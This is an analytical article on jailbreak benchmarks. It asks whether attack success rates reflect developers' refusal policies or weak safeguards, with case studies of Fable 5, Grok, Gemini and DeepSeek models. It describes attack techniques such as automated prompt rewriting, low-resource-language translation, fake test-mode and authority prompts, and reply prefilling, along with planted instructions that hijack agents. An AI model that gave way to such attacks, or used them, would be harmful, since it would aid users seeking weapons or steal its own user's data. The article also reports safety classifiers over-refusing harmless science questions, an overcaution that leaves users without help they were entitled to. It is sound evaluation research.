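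Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, but they heavily affected people who asked about science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93 percent to 56 percent with the safeguards active. Gleave ran into the same problem when he asked Fable 5 how sake ferments and the system treated it as a biology question.

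In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology requests diverted from Fable 5 by about 85 percent. Questions about lab results and school biology now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable there, but still reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

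FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, before the August update. Fable 5's perfect record therefore came partly from blocking many harmless requests, and it doesn't show that a developer could enforce a narrow rule equally well. GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence for that, at least on chemistry and explosives, where its filters let most plain requests through and the model itself refused them.

### Five hours and ten minutes

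Comparisons between companies leave many other differences uncontrolled. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies compares attacks on a single chat model. The same team needed about five hours to jailbreak it on a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

Davies attributes the difference to the developer's targeted investment in protecting a few subjects. He similarly explains why his team broke one model in ten minutes with a public attack but needed more than seven hours for another released six months later. In a public competition that his team helped run, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, which suggests that the second model did not take longer simply because it was smarter. The times are approximate, and Davies does not name the models or list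 the other harmful subjects. He says his team has broken every model it has tested, so investment has so far only delayed jailbreaks.

The developer probably forbade both subjects, since a tester would not need a jailbreak if the model answered plain requests, but the policy could still have treated them differently. FAR.AI's results are clearer. Gemini answered none of 72 plain requests about biological weapons and one of 72 about explosives, while Grok answered one and four, respectively. Both models refused plain requests on the two subjects almost equally often, but only their biological safeguards held against jailbreaks.

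Gleave says that investment did differ. According to him, all the developers started with biology, the focus of many of their voluntary commitments, and safeguards need about a year of testing and revision. He suspects that some companies never made chemical, nuclear and explosive weapons a top priority.

Gleave also thinks biology is easier to protect. Much of it is plainly harmless, and some questions, such as how to turn anthrax into an aerosol, have almost no legitimate use. Dangerous knowledge in chemistry is mostly about manufacturing, which has many ordinary uses. Malicious software resembles ordinary software, and writing ordinary software is a large part of what AI companies sell. In the threshold model, harmful and harmless requests are further apart in biology, so a company loses less money by setting a strict threshold there. Some of Davies's five hours may therefore reflect the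 subject or a wide safety margin.

But ambiguity cannot explain all of the gap, and investment in safeguards better explains most of it. Half of FAR.AI's requests were plainly malicious, and all four models refused every one of those when asked without a jailbreak. Gleave says that jailbreaks got answers to these requests almost as easily as to the technical requests that hid their purpose. Gemini and Grok failed on other subjects even when the line was clear, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up on all five subjects.

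### Whether permissive companies invest less

A company that wants few refusals may also be unwilling to pay for safeguards. Every safeguard takes money and staff time and blocks some innocent requests, and a company that advertises its willingness to answer has the least reason to accept those drawbacks. In that case, the permissive policy would still cause the weakness, because it would lead the company to spend less on safeguards. The dispute over whether to blame the policy or the safeguards would then be partly about wording.

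Gleave gives an example in which policy and investment are hard to separate. FAR.AI sometimes reports a universal jailbreak that it considers severe, and the developer replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap". Another developer treats the same kind of output as an emergency. Each is deciding where to spend engineers' time, but the decision also reflects a view about which harms matter, and such views make up much of a refusal policy.

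The link between permissiveness and low investment looks weak, though. Google is well funded and not permissive, yet Gemini broke on four of five subjects. SpaceXAI has a reputation for permissiveness, but Grok 4.5 did not break on biology. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern either way. Distinguishing permissiveness from weak safeguards is still useful, because a company can strengthen weak safeguards without forbidding anything new.

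### A safeguard that a permissive stance rules out

A permissive stance can also limit which safeguards a developer is willing to use. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request, the system usually passes it to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and later Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, but from a model that can give less help to someone planning an attack. SpaceXAI rejects this approach in Grok 4.6's model card: "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models." The company says it wants to preserve legitimate uses such as scientific research and protecting critical infrastructure.

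"Silently" does not describe Anthropic's system very well, since Anthropic says it designed the switch to be visible to the user. But SpaceXAI's complaint about lost capability is fair. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its classifiers catch so many of them. People who pay for Fable 5 to defend their networks are therefore mostly getting Opus 4.8.

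With a fallback, a user whose harmless question triggers the classifier gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. Because false alarms do less harm, the developer can set the classifier to trigger more readily. Without a fallback, the developer must either answer a borderline request at full strength or refuse it. SpaceXAI's promise therefore increases the downside of strong filtering but does not prevent it, and the company does filter for biological and chemical weapons on some products.

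The promise does not necessarily lead to fewer refusals, either. In SpaceXAI's cybersecurity test, Grok 4.6 complied with only 6.9 percent of the harmful and dual-use requests. If a security researcher's dual-use question triggers Fable 5's classifier, a weaker model will usually answer it, while Grok 4.6 may refuse to help with the same question.

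## The view that attack success rates mistake policy for failure

The third view is that part of a permissive model's attack success rate reflects a disagreement between its developer and the people who wrote the benchmark, not a failure of its safeguards.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Testers who compare attack success rates usually want to know how often an attack makes a model do something its provider forbids. The rates are a good guide to that only if the requests and the grading match the provider's rules. The paper's main example of a mismatch is a set of 160 requests that Chu and colleagues wrote to violate the usage policies of large providers such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. The models in that study answered between 31 and 52 percent of these requests without any attack, and in some categories, including adult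 content, the figure reached 80 percent or more.

One of the adult-content requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that answering either would violate any reasonable reading of the policies. Chu and colleagues had also cited success rates above 80 percent on requests about political activities as evidence that jailbreaks overcame an explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten of these requests against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that the policy plainly allowed.

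These providers were not especially permissive, so the problem was carelessly written requests. But the less a developer's policy prohibits, the more of a benchmark's requests it allows, even if those requests were written carefully.

### Two models that both score 46 percent

Suppose a developer's policy forbids a share *q* of a benchmark's requests and permits the rest. Under attack, the model answers a share *a* of the permitted requests and a share *b* of the forbidden ones. Its attack success rate (ASR) is then:

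ASR = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

The first term covers answers the developer allowed, and the second covers actual jailbreaks. xAI's own jailbreak metric for Grok comes closer to measuring the breach rate, *b*, than most public benchmarks do.

Suppose a permissive model's policy forbids 60 percent of the requests. The model answers all the permitted ones, and the attack gets answers to 10 percent of the forbidden ones. Its attack success rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46 percent. A strict model whose policy forbids every request gets the same score if the attack gets answers to 46 percent of them, even though its safeguards fail nearly five times as often.

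A tester can tell the two models apart by measuring how often each complies without an attack. If both follow their policies when asked plainly, the permissive model answers 40 percent of the requests and the strict one answers none. The tester can then estimate each model's breach rate from only the requests it refused. Of every 100 requests, the permissive model refused 60 and the attack got it to answer 6 of those, while the strict model refused all 100 and the attack got it to answer 46.

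This method fails if a model's safeguards are so weak that it answers forbidden requests even when asked plainly. A strict developer with such a model would appear to have a permissive policy, and only a clear statement of the policy could correct that impression.

The plain requests also need as many attempts as the attack gets, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model answers a request 1 percent of the time, a user who asks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers unusually random. The model answered 83 percent of the requests at least once. Chu and colleagues had reported 31 percent for a single attempt, although the two teams used different graders. If an attack gets 50 attempts and the plain request gets only one, some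 of the success attributed to the attack will be due to repeated attempts.

### What HarmBench counts as harm

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 50 prompts in the DeepSeek-R1 test, is one of the benchmarks most exposed to this objection. It contains 510 harmful tasks, 110 of which involve images. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and used the summary to guide the writing of tasks that they thought violated laws or widely held norms. They also tried to remove tasks that many people would request for good reasons. HarmBench therefore resembles a broad refusal policy based on the rules of four companies, none of which is usually cited as a permissive developer.

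The table below compares HarmBench's seven categories with a hypothetical policy that, much like xAI's, forbids only requests that show a clear intent to cause severe harm. A developer could reasonably sort several entries differently.

| HarmBench category | Forbidden by the narrow policy | Open or debatable |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime and unauthorized intrusion | Hacking and malware | Getting past CAPTCHAs |
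| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | Chemical and biological weapons | Illegal drugs |
| Copyright violations | | Copyrighted books and lyrics |
| Misinformation and disinformation | | Propaganda, election interference, defamation |
| Harassment and bullying | Encouraging self-harm | Harassment, hate speech |
| Illegal activities | Violent crime, human trafficking, illegal weapons, encouraging suicide | Fraud, extortion, theft, vandalism |
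| General harm | | Graphic or age-restricted content, unsafe practices, privacy violations |

Copyright accounts for 100 of HarmBench's 400 text-only tasks, so a developer that let its model reproduce copyrighted text would forbid at most three quarters of the tasks. This would barely raise the model's attack success rate, because HarmBench counts a copyright task as successful only if the model reproduces the protected text. Vicuna 7B, a small open model, did so for 2 percent of the copyright tasks when asked directly. Permitting other categories would affect the rate more, because the grader counts any clear attempt at the task, even code with errors, though not an answer that only discusses the task.

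Mazeika and colleagues expected developers to care about different harms, so they grouped the tasks to let each developer test for the harms it wanted to prevent. A tester could therefore calculate a separate score for the middle column of the table. Their results suggest that this score would sometimes still be bad. Attacks on the Baichuan 2 and Starling models succeeded most often in the category that covers chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and probably no developer would deliberately permit the weapons tasks.

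HarmBench also includes a plain-request test, so the correction from the previous example can be applied here. On its 200 standard tasks, which need no image or background text, Mistral 7B answered 46 percent of plain requests and GPT-4 Turbo 7 percent. The last two columns give the estimated share of initially refused requests that each attack got the model to answer.

| Attack | Mistral 7B: ASR | GPT-4 Turbo: ASR | Mistral 7B: refusals unlocked | GPT-4 Turbo: refusals unlocked |
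|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts refined against GPT-4, then reused | 83.4% | 81.9% | 69% | 81% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 61.0% | 39.0% | 28% | 34% |
| Rewriting that explores several branches | 78.0% | 41.7% | 59% | 37% |
| Optimised text strings reused from other models | 84.3% | 21.0% | 71% | 15% |

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo looks weaker than Mistral 7B against the first two attacks, although the first had an advantage because its prompts were refined against GPT-4. Mistral 7B still looks much weaker against the other two. Its willingness to answer plain requests explains part of its high scores, but not how easily the optimised strings overcame its remaining refusals.

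The last two columns are minimums, because an attack can also spoil a request that the model would have answered. For example, a persuasion attack succeeded 25 percent of the time on Mistral 7B, compared with 46 percent for plain requests. It is also unclear how much of that 46 percent reflects the company's policy. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Mistral's training included no specific safety measures, so the model may have answered some requests that the company would have preferred it to refuse.

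### The resilience gap

MLCommons includes the plain-request test in its score, the resilience gap, which is the percentage of safe answers to plain requests minus the percentage under attack. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) sent 1,200 plain requests to 39 models with downloadable weights, then disguised the same requests with known jailbreak techniques and sent them again. On average, safe answers fell from 79.9 to 60.1 percent, a gap of about 20 points.

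The gap is a clearly better measure for the two models that tied at 46 percent. Each model answers permitted requests with or without an attack, so those requests cancel out, leaving *qb*. The gap is 6 points for the permissive model and 46 for the strict one.

But the gap, *qb*, can be small because *q* is small, even when the breach rate *b* is high. If a policy forbids a tenth of the requests and the safeguards fail on every one of them, the gap is only 10 points, half the average that Goel and colleagues found. The gap is also at most 10 points when a strict developer's model already answers 90 percent of plain requests. A model that answers most plain requests therefore looks resilient, whether its policy allows those answers or its safeguards fail to prevent them.

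Ranking subjects only by how far their share of safe answers fell under attack would put sexual content first and hate last. Sexual content had the smallest drop, 6.4 points, but its share of safe answers was the lowest of any subject both before the attacks (59.3 percent) and during them (52.9 percent). Hate had the largest drop, 25.7 points, but it started with the highest share, 88.9 percent, and 63.2 percent of its answers were still safe under attack.

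Dividing the gap by the baseline gives the approximate share of safe answers that the attacks removed, which was 11 percent for sexual content and 29 percent for hate. By this measure, models still resist attacks better on sexual content, perhaps because models that readily answer such requests refuse only the most blatant ones, which are also the easiest to recognise in disguise. Dividing by the baseline does not adjust for differences in how difficult the remaining requests are.

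Letter grades have the same weakness. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a system gets the lowest grade, Poor, if more than 46.3 percent of its answers are unsafe. Four of the 39 systems kept their grade under attack. Keeping a grade of Good would be impressive, but a system that started at Poor could not drop any lower.

Goel and colleagues adopt a definition of jailbreaking based on what developers intended, but they grade answers by MLCommons' standard of harm. They also withhold the models' names, so outsiders cannot compare the results with each developer's policy. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) keep the paired test in a later proposal, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They recommend that testers report results separately for each type of attack and check whether the grader works equally well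 on all types.

### How graders change the score

The simplest kind of grader searches each answer for common refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared this method with two others in October. They tried eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. The other two graders were a classifier trained on human preferences between answers and the language model Qwen3-30B, which judged whether each answer refused the request and, if not, how specific and convincing it was.

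One attack translated the requests into languages that are scarce in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0 percent of the time according to the keyword search, 62.7 percent according to the classifier and 2.7 percent according to Qwen3-30B. When the researchers read 50 of one model's answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal, so the keyword search counted them as jailbreaks.

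The true rate may differ from 2.7 percent, because nobody had independently checked Qwen3-30B's judgments in this experiment. Qwen3-30B was also not always the strictest grader. For an attack that hides the request inside layers of fiction, it counted 37.3 percent of attempts as successful, while the classifier counted none.

Grading errors could easily put permissive models at a disadvantage. A keyword search cannot distinguish a harmful answer from one that discusses the subject harmlessly or corrects the user's assumptions, and a model trained to avoid stock refusals will probably give more of these harmless answers. Even a grader that is equally accurate on two models can favour one of them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the grader is right about 80 percent of the answers from each. It still reports success rates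 of 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other, because most of its mistakes on the first are missed successes and most of its mistakes on the second are failures counted as successes.

This problem could also affect the resilience gap. On a test set of attacked requests, Goel and colleagues' grader missed 17.1 percent of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of safe ones. If *s* is the true share of unsafe answers, the grader should flag a share of 0.829*s* + 0.297(1 − *s*). It flagged 39.9 percent of answers under attack, which implies a true share of about 19 percent, slightly below the 20.1 percent it flagged for plain requests.

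The baseline also needs correcting, but these error rates cannot apply to it. If they did, the grader would have flagged at least 29.7 percent of the answers even if all were safe, and it flagged fewer. It must have raised false alarms less often on plain requests than on disguised ones, so unless the test set was unrepresentative, grading errors could account for much of the gap. Goel and colleagues say the grader is not accurate enough for a full release but consider its signal stable enough for assigning grades.

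Comparisons between models seem to depend less on the choice of grader than the scores themselves do. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, graded 79 models with both a keyword search and the language model GPT-4o-mini. The two sets of attack success rates had a correlation of 0.86, so models that did badly with one grader usually did badly with the other. In the October study, the same model had the highest average success rate under all three graders, even though the ranking of the attacks changed completely. But neither of Helm and colleagues' graders took the developers' policies into account, so their agreement does not show that the models with high scores had weak safeguards.

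### Requests that are dangerous under any policy

The main reply to the policy objection is that some answers are dangerous whether or not the developer allows them. A nerve agent made with a model's help is just as deadly if the developer permitted that help. On this view, the raw attack success rate is worth reporting because it measures how much harmful help a determined user can get. The two models that score 46 percent give an attacker the same number of harmful answers, so the public has little reason to care which answers the developer had prohibited.

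The breach rate also has a loophole, because a developer could lower it by dropping the rules that are enforced worst. Suppose the strict developer, whose model answers 46 of 100 forbidden requests under attack, deletes the rules covering 40 of those 46. The policy now forbids 60 requests, of which the model answers 6 under attack, so the breach rate falls from 46 to 10 percent even though the model hasn't changed. The attack success rate would still be 46 percent, which is a good reason to publish both.

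The raw rate is a crude measure of exposure, though, because it counts a response containing a song lyric the same as one about a weapon and ignores what people can already find elsewhere. One of the HarmBench researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three sets. The researcher found answers to 55 percent of the requests from one older benchmark, MaliciousInstruct, and 50 percent from another, AdvBench, but to none of HarmBench's contextual tasks, which come with specific background, such as details about a person the user wants to deceive.

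Mistral 7B answered 86 percent of those contextual tasks when asked plainly, compared with 20 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. For a model like Mistral 7B, how often it complies without an attack is a more worrying measure of exposure than the attack success rate, because the user needs no skill or persistence to get the answer.

Testers can avoid much of the dispute by using only requests that nearly every developer forbids. *q* is then close to 1 for every model, and the attack success rate is close to the breach rate. FAR.AI did roughly this in the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Grok 4.5 answered so few of the plain requests in those tests that a permissive policy could explain at most about four percentage points of an attack success rate on the same list. That is far too little to account for its universal jailbreaks.

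## DeepSeek-R1: did the 100% result show a permissive policy?

At the end of January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that they had jailbroken DeepSeek-R1 on all 50 harmful requests they tried. The score is good evidence that R1's safeguards were weak, but we can infer little from it about what DeepSeek wanted R1 to refuse. It also doesn't show that R1 was easier to break than a model with ordinary safety training.

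### Fifty requests, up to 240 tries at each

The researchers picked the 50 requests at random from HarmBench. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes the automated attack. One language model writes a batch of disguised versions of a request, and software scores each one by how likely it makes other, open models to start their reply by agreeing. Another model explains why the best versions scored well, and that explanation guides the next batch. At the paper's usual settings, this produces 240 prompts for each request. The researchers then send these prompts to the target and check the apparent successes by hand. Cisco put the cost of its whole assessment at less than $50.

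Cisco ran every model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. DeepSeek avoids this setting when it tests reasoning models because it makes them repeat themselves, according to its technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The setting is unlikely to explain the 50 successful attacks.

The researchers counted a request as jailbroken if they found any prompt that got R1 to answer it, so R1 may have refused many disguised versions of a request before it answered one. This makes Cisco's statement that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt" easy to misread.

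SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* names the five models that Cisco compared with R1. The table combines scores from press reports of Cisco's chart with those in the paper by Sabbaghi and colleagues.

| Model | Attack success rate | Requests answered, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 32 |
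| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | 26% (press) or 56% (paper) | 13 or 28 |

The attack failed on only two more requests against Llama 3.1, which Meta had given conventional safety training, than against R1. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. If an attack's true success rate were 94.2 percent, it would succeed 50 times out of 50 about 5 percent of the time (0.942 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.05). With 95 percent confidence, R1's true rate was therefore above about 94 percent, a range that includes Llama's 96 percent. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the attack failed twice in their combined 100 attempts, both failures would be on Llama about a quarter of the time.

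The test does separate R1 from the other models. If R1 and GPT-4o were equally easy to break, all seven failed attacks would fall on GPT-4o by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But the scores also depend on the attack. TechRadar's *DeepSeek 'incredibly vulnerable' to attacks, research claims* gives o1-preview an attack success rate of 26 percent, the lowest in the test. In the paper, published days later, o1-preview's rate was 56 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant of the five models.

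Sabbaghi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 without Llama Guard, Meta's separate filter. They also attacked Cygnet, a model derived from Llama 3 that has a strict safety filter, and succeeded on only one request in 50. Llama's high score evidently came more from missing safeguards than from anything permanent about the model.

### The missing baseline

Neither Cisco nor Sabbaghi and colleagues reported how many of the 50 requests R1 would answer without an attack. This would be a serious gap for most scores, but a score of 100 percent means the attack got answers to every request, including any that DeepSeek forbade. R1's breach rate in the sample was therefore 100 percent unless DeepSeek allowed all 50 requests.

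The baseline still affects how strong the test's evidence is. If DeepSeek forbade 35 of the requests, 35 successes out of 35 would put the true breach rate above about 92 percent. If it forbade only five, five successes out of five would show only that the rate was above about 55 percent.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a broad study of R1's behaviour, provides a baseline. The researchers had R1 write jailbreaks for HarmBench requests and tested four models on both the plain requests and the jailbreaks. The last column gives the minimum share of initially refused requests that the jailbreaks got each model to answer.

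| Model | No-attack compliance | Attack success rate | Refusals unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 76.0% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 73.0% | 73% |

If R1 had also answered 30 percent of Cisco's 50 requests when asked plainly, a permissive policy could explain 15 of the 50 successes but not the other 35, which R1 would have answered only because of the attack.

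The table also weakens the idea that a model must be easier to break if it refuses less. Gemma 2 refused almost every plain request, yet the attack succeeded on it about as often as on R1. Under attack, R1 kept a slightly larger share of its refusals than Gemma or Llama, although both are much smaller models.

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama on R1's answers. It refused almost all harmful requests made without a jailbreak, as did the GPT, Claude and Gemini models they tested. They also tried a dozen jailbreaks, adding the full R1 to the test, and found R1 "somewhat less robust" than the others. This verdict is much milder than Cisco's, which was published only days earlier.

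The choice of attack matters as much for later versions. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives R1-0528, an updated R1, a success score of 30.0 percent on plain harmful requests and 39.6 percent on a set of 96 jailbreak prompts. Also in 2025, the US standards agency NIST used a common jailbreak to get that model to answer 94 percent of malicious requests. An attack success rate depends on both the model and the attack, and Cisco used a strong attack.

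### Whether cheap training damaged R1's safety

Cisco suggested that R1's inexpensive training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning, reasoning in which the model checks its own work, and distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. Cisco did not test R1 before and after any of them. Distillation is probably not the cause, because DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from R1, not to make R1 itself. Low cost alone doesn't explain the result either, since Llama 3.1 came from a far richer company and did almost as badly.

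DeepSeek-V3 allows a better test of the other two methods. It is DeepSeek's ordinary chat model and shares a base model with R1. The main difference is that R1 went through extensive reasoning training. Three studies compared the two models without outside filters.

| Study | V3, plain | R1, plain | V3, attacked | R1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 18.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% | 72.5% |
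| Ying and colleagues, in Chinese | 9.3% | 22.5% | 99.1% | 87.3% |
| Ying and colleagues, in English | 12.9% | 62.2% | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 17.6% | 25.2% | 36.4% | 85.9% |

The second and third rows come from Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*. They report in their summary that R1's attack success rate was 30.4% higher than V3's. This is a difference in percentage points, and it comes from plain requests rather than jailbreaks. Averaged over four categories and two languages, V3 gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of the plain requests and R1 to 42.3%, a gap of about 31 points. R1's rate was nearly four times V3's. Under jailbreaks, V3 did slightly worse than R1. The jailbreak results in the table cover only ten types of request, so they are not a matched comparison with the plain ones.

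All three studies found that R1 answered harmful requests more often than V3 when asked plainly, so reasoning training may well have weakened its refusals. Their results with jailbreaks differed. DeepSeek found R1 far worse than V3, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found it a little worse, and Ying and colleagues found it a little better. If refusing less always made a model easier to break, R1 should have done worse than V3 in all three studies.

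Some of the gap on plain requests also comes from grading, because R1's written reasoning can contain harmful details even when its final answer does not. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench test, V3 was safe on 67 percent of plain requests and R1 on 35 percent. When the graders saw only R1's final answers, its score rose to 58 percent, so most of the 32-point gap came from its visible reasoning. Harmful reasoning is still a danger for anyone who shows it to users, but it does not mean that R1's final answer complied with the request.

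DeepSeek did give R1 safety training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training a reward model on 106,000 prompts, with responses labelled safe or unsafe, to score R1's answers for safety. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used reward-model scores for safety and helpfulness only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. It says that with more steps, the model could learn to exploit flaws in the reward instead of improving. R1's reasoning training cost about $294,000 in total at rental prices, not counting the base model, so a longer safety stage would probably not have cost much by industry standards.

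Outside researchers later added safety training to R1 models. The retrained versions, presented in *RealSafe-R1* (2025), refused both openly harmful requests and jailbreaks that the originals had answered. This suggests that R1's training lacked something that could be added later, and that reasoning training had not made refusal impossible. In one less persuasive example, the original model answered a question about ways of executing a person by listing historical and current methods, as an encyclopedia would, and the retrained model refused. Some of the improvement may therefore be over-refusal.

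### The same model with a filter

DeepSeek released R1 without publishing a safety evaluation, as FAR.AI complained in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. DeepSeek later added a long one to its technical paper, with results for R1 alone and with the "risk control system" that runs on DeepSeek's official service.

This system compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a set of safety standards to DeepSeek-V3, which checks whether R1's answer breaks any of them. The service can then retract the answer. DeepSeek tested the system with 1,120 harmful questions in Chinese and English, first on their own and then combined with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232.

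| System | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, attacked | Rejections, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

R1 alone and GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to similar shares of the plain questions. Under attack, R1's share rose by 61 percentage points and GPT-4o's by eight. A difference in refusal policy cannot explain this gap, because the two models' shares were nearly the same before the attack.

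The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, since the figures for GPT-4o, Claude and o1 include whatever filters their companies run. Qwen2.5, which also has downloadable weights, is a fairer match for R1 without added filters, and it resisted the attacks much better.

The first two rows come close to the best experiment for separating the effects of policy and safeguards. The model and the questions stayed the same, DeepSeek added one safeguard, a filter, and unsafe answers under attack fell from 85.9 to 4.3 percent. The drop probably overstates how well the filter works, because DeepSeek designed both the filter and the test, and the attacks were fixed templates that did not adapt when the filter blocked them. Every question was harmful, so the results do not show how many innocent conversations the filter would interrupt. Even so, this simple filter evidently stopped most of the attacks that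 succeeded against R1 alone.

DeepSeek recommends that businesses running R1 themselves build a similar filter, which leaves the matter to the customer much as Mistral does.

### A broad policy on paper

The safety standards that V3 applies are the closest thing to a published refusal policy for R1, and they are not permissive. They forbid advice on hacking, fraud, and making weapons, drugs and controlled biochemicals. They also forbid profanity, harsh mockery, gambling predictions, advice on exploiting legal loopholes, and instructions for getting around network restrictions. Predicting a stock market crash within six months could also break them. They would rule out writing a roast for a user, which OpenAI's rules would generally allow. They also require answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations.

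These standards govern DeepSeek's service, and the company may have applied looser ones to the downloadable model. *DeepSeek-R1* says only that the training labels followed "predefined safety guidelines". But the paper lists plans for making explosives, obtained through jailbreaks, among the risks of releasing R1, which suggests that DeepSeek didn't mean to allow them.

R1 also refuses to discuss some subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, which does not fit the idea that it was built to answer anything. Ying and colleagues found results consistent with this. They based their requests on China's official security requirements for generative AI, which include a category for violations of "core socialist values", such as subversion, separatism and terrorism. In Chinese, R1 gave unsafe answers to 14.8 percent of the requests in this category, its lowest rate among the four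 categories they scored, but in English it did so for 59.5 percent. R1's political caution depended heavily on the language, which is more typical of uneven training than of a deliberate choice to permit the subject.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models more directly on politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading responses echoing Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service, so a filter on that service cannot be the cause. Repeating an official line is different from refusing, and some of it may come from the models' training text, but it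 doesn't support the idea that DeepSeek wanted its models to speak freely.

Copyright is the best candidate for an area where R1's policy was permissive. The model would write out song lyrics on request, and DeepSeek partly attributes R1's poor HarmBench score to such answers. But if DeepSeek used the usual 400 text tasks, copyright accounts for at most 25 of the 65 percentage points of unsafe answers. Copyright explains none of Cisco's result, because Sabbaghi and colleagues drew their 50 requests from a part of HarmBench that contains no copyright tasks.

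Readers can mostly interpret CAISI's jailbreak test without knowing what DeepSeek allowed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the requests as "overtly malicious", so even a policy that forbade only requests with clear harmful intent should have covered them. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the US models. One of the US models was gpt-oss, whose weights are also free to download, so releasing weights does not by itself explain the gap.

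CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It planted malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. On average, agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on leading US models. Even the most permissive refusal policy doesn't require an agent to steal its own user's passwords, so this weakness must lie in the safeguards.

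The US government has a stake in these results. When NIST published them, the commerce secretary said they showed that "American AI dominates". But DeepSeek's own figures for R1 suggest the same conclusion, even though DeepSeek had reason to want a better result.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro refuses everything and still breaks

By 2026, DeepSeek had a model that looked much stricter. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused 100 percent of these requests when asked plainly.

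The researchers then tried three attacks that need little skill. The first, a public jailbreak that pretends to put the model into a test mode, took about 15 minutes and succeeded every time. It had been written for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged. The second attack, which claimed special authority for the user, took about 45 minutes. The third, which put words into the beginning of the model's reply, took about 150 minutes. Each of these two succeeded 99.6 percent of the time overall, with rates from 98 to 100 percent across the subjects. The jailbroken model remained nearly as capable as before in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were not useless to the attackers.

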